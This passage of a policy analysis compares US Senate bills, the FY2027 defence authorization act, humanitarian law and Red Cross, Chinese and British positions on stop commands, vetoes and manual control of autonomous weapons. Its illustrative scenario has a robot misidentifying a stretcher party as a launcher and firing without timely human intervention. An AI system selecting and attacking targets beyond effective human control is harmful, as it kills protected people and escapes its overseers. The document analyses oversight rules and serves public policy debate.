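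Other parts of the bill are stricter. Before the military could field a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify it. An independent team would first attack the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming and spoofing, and testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. The squad's robots may not need this certificate, since they have a supervisor, but a robot that kept choosing targets after losing its link would be hard to exempt.

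The bill would also require regular checks of whether operators can still identify targets and assess threats by hand, which should slow the loss of skill from long periods of monitoring. It would protect operators from reprisal for reporting an inadequate interface. A central repository would collect incident reports, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but never fired. Armies lack such data for ground robots, although Congress would receive it in classified briefings.

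### Manual control when the radio is jammed

Kelly's manual-control clause applies when an enemy is interfering with the robot, but the operator may be unable to reach the robot then. How useful the clause is depends on what has failed.

Manual control is a sensible fallback if an enemy spoofs GPS and the footbridge robot's software wrongly calculates that the robot is in the next field. As long as the control link works and the operator can see the bridge through the camera, they can drive the robot until the false signal stops.

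A statute can require a company to install a manual mode, but the operator can't use it to steer the robot if the enemy jams the control link. In the earlier illustrative numbers, a takeover works only 14% of the time during heavy fighting.

A company could comply by running a fibre-optic cable to the robot. It could also fit a socket for a handheld controller, since the bill doesn't specify who must be able to take control or from how far away. A soldier would have to walk up to the junction robot to use the socket. That could help recover the robot after a battle, but it wouldn't save a stretcher party during the fighting.

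The clause also doesn't cover the error that causes most of the trouble in the example. When the software mistakes a stretcher for a launcher on a clear night with a good link, nothing has degraded and nobody is jamming or spoofing anything. The bill would then require a way to intervene or end the attack, which a stop command would satisfy. It therefore doesn't require manual control in the conditions where the operator could use it most easily, although it does where manual control is hardest to provide.

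The term "fail-safe" adds to the confusion. Engineers normally use it for a machine that goes into a safe state when something fails, as a lift does when its brakes clamp shut after a power cut. For an armed robot, the safe state is usually a locked gun. Manual control isn't a safe state, because it depends on the camera, the radio and the operator all still working. Two separate rules would be clearer, one that locks the gun when contact is lost and one that lets the operator take over whenever there is contact.

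### Bills that restrict the robot instead

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8. The bill comes closer to the first of those two rules. If communications fail or degrade, an autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not be allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The Pentagon's 2012 policy had a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

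This restriction works without a radio, but an enemy with a jammer can use it to disarm the junction robot, as they could with a gun that locks when contact breaks.

It is not entirely clear how Schiff's rule applies to the field robot, because the rule mentions types of target as well as individual ones. A lawyer might argue that an operator who chose "enemy vehicles" in the evening had already selected every enemy vehicle that arrived that night. Another could reply that the operator has to pick out the particular vehicle. Under the first reading, the robot could attack a misidentified ambulance after losing contact, and the rule would offer little protection. Congress would need to settle which reading applies.

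Schiff's design requirements include clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". They therefore require a stop command, with no exception for difficult designs, but not manual control. The HALO Act would also make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and require that commander to review any use of force against targets that nobody had authorised. Testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment. Unfortunately, this check is optional, although it would expose the problem with a five-second warning.

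Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. One covers supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed vehicles against attacks by missiles, military vehicles and other objects, but not weapons that select people as targets.

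Gillibrand's bill would also allow semi-autonomous weapons, but only if they had no mode in which they were meant to work autonomously. The squad's junction robot has a setting that lets it fire unless the operator intervenes, so the bill would ban the robot even if nobody ever used that setting. The manufacturer would have to remove the setting.

That would mean the squad couldn't switch modes if enemy soldiers attacked in large numbers. But it would also prevent the decision that killed the stretcher party in the example, when a squad leader who was short of soldiers changed the setting for one night.

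The bill requires somebody to have the authority and "practical ability" to pause, override, deactivate or terminate the system in the high-risk uses of AI that it would still allow. The word "practical" improves on Kelly's wording. A manufacturer can show that a button exists, but practical ability also depends on the communications link, how much warning the operator gets and how busy the operator is.

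### The defence authorization bill

These bills could have an effect without passing on their own. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on its version of the annual defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784. It based the bill's autonomous weapons provisions largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added substantial parts of the proposal Kelly had developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions.

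According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require that weapons allow operators to supervise them, include methods for intervening or terminating, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Its account doesn't mention Kelly's two qualifications. If the committee kept them, the requirement is weaker than it sounds.

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also have put the Pentagon's existing review process into law. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation would have to establish that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. With so little money, the office could hardly run the long trials needed to find rare errors.

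*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) places the oversight rules in its part on AI, under section 1653, "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". Another section calls for an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' skills. The bill would also establish a robotic and autonomous systems command, similar to the Autonomous Warfare Command Hegseth announced in September.

The Senate's wording was subject to negotiation with the House of Representatives. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8, which combines its own bill with the version the House passed on July 22. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress had urged Congress to include robust limits.

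The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy for unmanned surface vessels. Those sections don't show whether the Senate's rules on human oversight were kept. Negotiators can reword or drop anything that only one chamber proposed, so a company that wants to sell robots to the Pentagon should find the counterpart of section 1653 in the final act and check whether it still mentions manual control, and with what qualifications. Until then, Directive 3000.09 is the safer guide.

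### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, but it has no rule about manual controls or stop buttons. Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it accepts that some of its rules bind every country as customary law.

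People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law also protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting and the medics who carry them, so recognising enemy uniforms isn't enough to determine whom the junction robot may shoot.

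Manual control can change which precautions are feasible. If the operator has 20 seconds and a camera they can move, a second look may be a feasible precaution, and the law would then require it, but the operator can't take that precaution with a fixed camera and a robot that fires after five seconds. The officers who choose and deploy the robot also have to take feasible precautions, so an army shouldn't assume that buying worse cameras reduces its legal duties.

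Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Suppose the squad leader sets the field robot at dusk to fire at enemy vehicles until dawn, and it fires three times. If the whole night is one attack, the squad leader could do most of the checking at dusk. If each burst is a separate attack, somebody arguably has to check each target, and the robot should wait for approval. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, which seems to favour counting each burst separately, but armies have long treated an artillery barrage as one attack.

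The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful supports having a stop command. It doesn't clearly require one on every weapon, because states have never treated artillery shells as illegal for being impossible to recall. The argument for a stop command is stronger for a robot that stays at a junction all night, because the situation can change many times before it fires and the army could fit the command cheaply.

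Under Article 36, states that have joined the protocol must also check whether a new weapon would break international law. A reviewer of the squad's robots would need to know how they work in each setting and how often they confuse stretchers with launchers. A video of an operator taking over on a quiet test range wouldn't show either.

### The Red Cross, China and Britain

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. They would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. They would also require people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

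The Red Cross is stricter than the proposal for manual control about human targets, since it would ban the junction robot from choosing them even if a soldier could take it over instantly. It is looser about military vehicles, which it might let the field robot attack with only a stop command and a veto, provided there were no civilians in the field, though the lost ambulance shows how hard that is to guarantee.

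China defines unacceptable weapons much more narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks lists five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can terminate it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Many analysts take this to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. On that reading, a working off switch is enough to make a robot acceptable, even if it kills indiscriminately.

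The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This is close to the wording of the proposal for manual control, but China's version requires a stop command and doesn't require anyone to be able to drive the robot or aim its gun. Even a stop command would be hard to guarantee if China meant "at any time" literally, because that would include times when the enemy is jamming the link.

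British policy is flexible in a different way. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could be real-time supervision or setting limits on the weapon beforehand. The ministry reasons that the right kind of control varies from case to case. This is partly right, since the field robot and the junction robot need different overrides. But the campaigners at Article 36 had argued in 2013 that setting a mission's parameters was clearly not enough, and the 2022 policy still allowed human involvement to take that form.

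### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In 2019 they adopted the guiding principles that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that people and machines may interact in different ways and at different stages of a weapon's life. Both a stop command and careful planning before a mission would fit these principles.

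An expert group then worked on more detailed wording. In 2025 its chair circulated a draft that described an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target "without intervention by a human user". By that description, the junction robot wouldn't be acting as an autonomous weapon while the operator was driving it and firing its gun. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Supporters of strict rules wanted the word "control", while the United States has long preferred "judgement" because it thinks people can use a weapon responsibly without controlling everything it does.

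The group adopted its report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) says the same two countries heavily watered down the report. He supports binding rules, so he gives that side more space, but he describes the wording changes in useful detail.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva two months later. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen also backed a deadline of one year. Pakistan said the conference's decision would determine whether the convention remained credible.

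By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, around all the operative parts of the proposal. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than negotiate. Others wanted the new text mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, but nobody seemed sure what that term meant.

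The majority made further concessions overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both had been removed. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

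Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow hadn't authorised it to agree to any negotiations. This position reflects an older argument, also made by American diplomats, that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. Both governments have doubted the need for a new treaty. The United States has also argued that better sensors and guidance can reduce harm to civilians, so premature restrictions might prevent armies from developing safer weapons.

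Supporters of a treaty reply that armies are already using this technology. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said delay puts civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, expected years more discussion without a meaningful solution. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States can now each veto any later step towards binding rules within the convention.

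The objectors are right that existing law covers the worst cases. Deliberately shooting a stretcher party is already illegal, so banning it doesn't require a new treaty. But existing law doesn't settle whether a squad leader can authorise a whole night of attacks at once, or how much time an operator must have to intervene. A treaty could settle these questions, but only with more specific wording than "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Even a successful negotiation might have left the army in the example free to choose its own warning time.

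States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then block the text. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one. A treaty without them might still influence what their allies buy and what companies sell.

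### The texts and the three overrides

Kelly's bill, the Senate committee's bill and the Red Cross position all call for supervision while a weapon is operating. Directive 3000.09 and British policy allow it but don't always require it. The table shows which overrides each text calls for. "Qualified" means that the requirement applies only where it is practicable and suits the weapon's design.

| Text | Stop command | Veto | Manual control |
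|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with no time limit | Only a way to end attacks, for supervised weapons | No |
| S. 4682 (Kelly) | This or a veto, qualified | This or a stop command, qualified | When autonomy has degraded or is under attack, qualified |
| S. 4697 (Schiff) | Yes | Not separately | Not in its design rules |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Yes, as appropriate | Some form of override, as appropriate | No |
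| S. 4784 (Senate committee) | This or a veto | This or a stop command | As a fail-safe |
| Additional Protocol I | Duty to cancel unlawful attacks, but no design rule | Same duty | No |
| Red Cross position | Yes, in time to work | Timely intervention | No |
| China's 2022 paper | Yes, at any time | No | No |
| British policy | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |
| Review Conference, November 2026 | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
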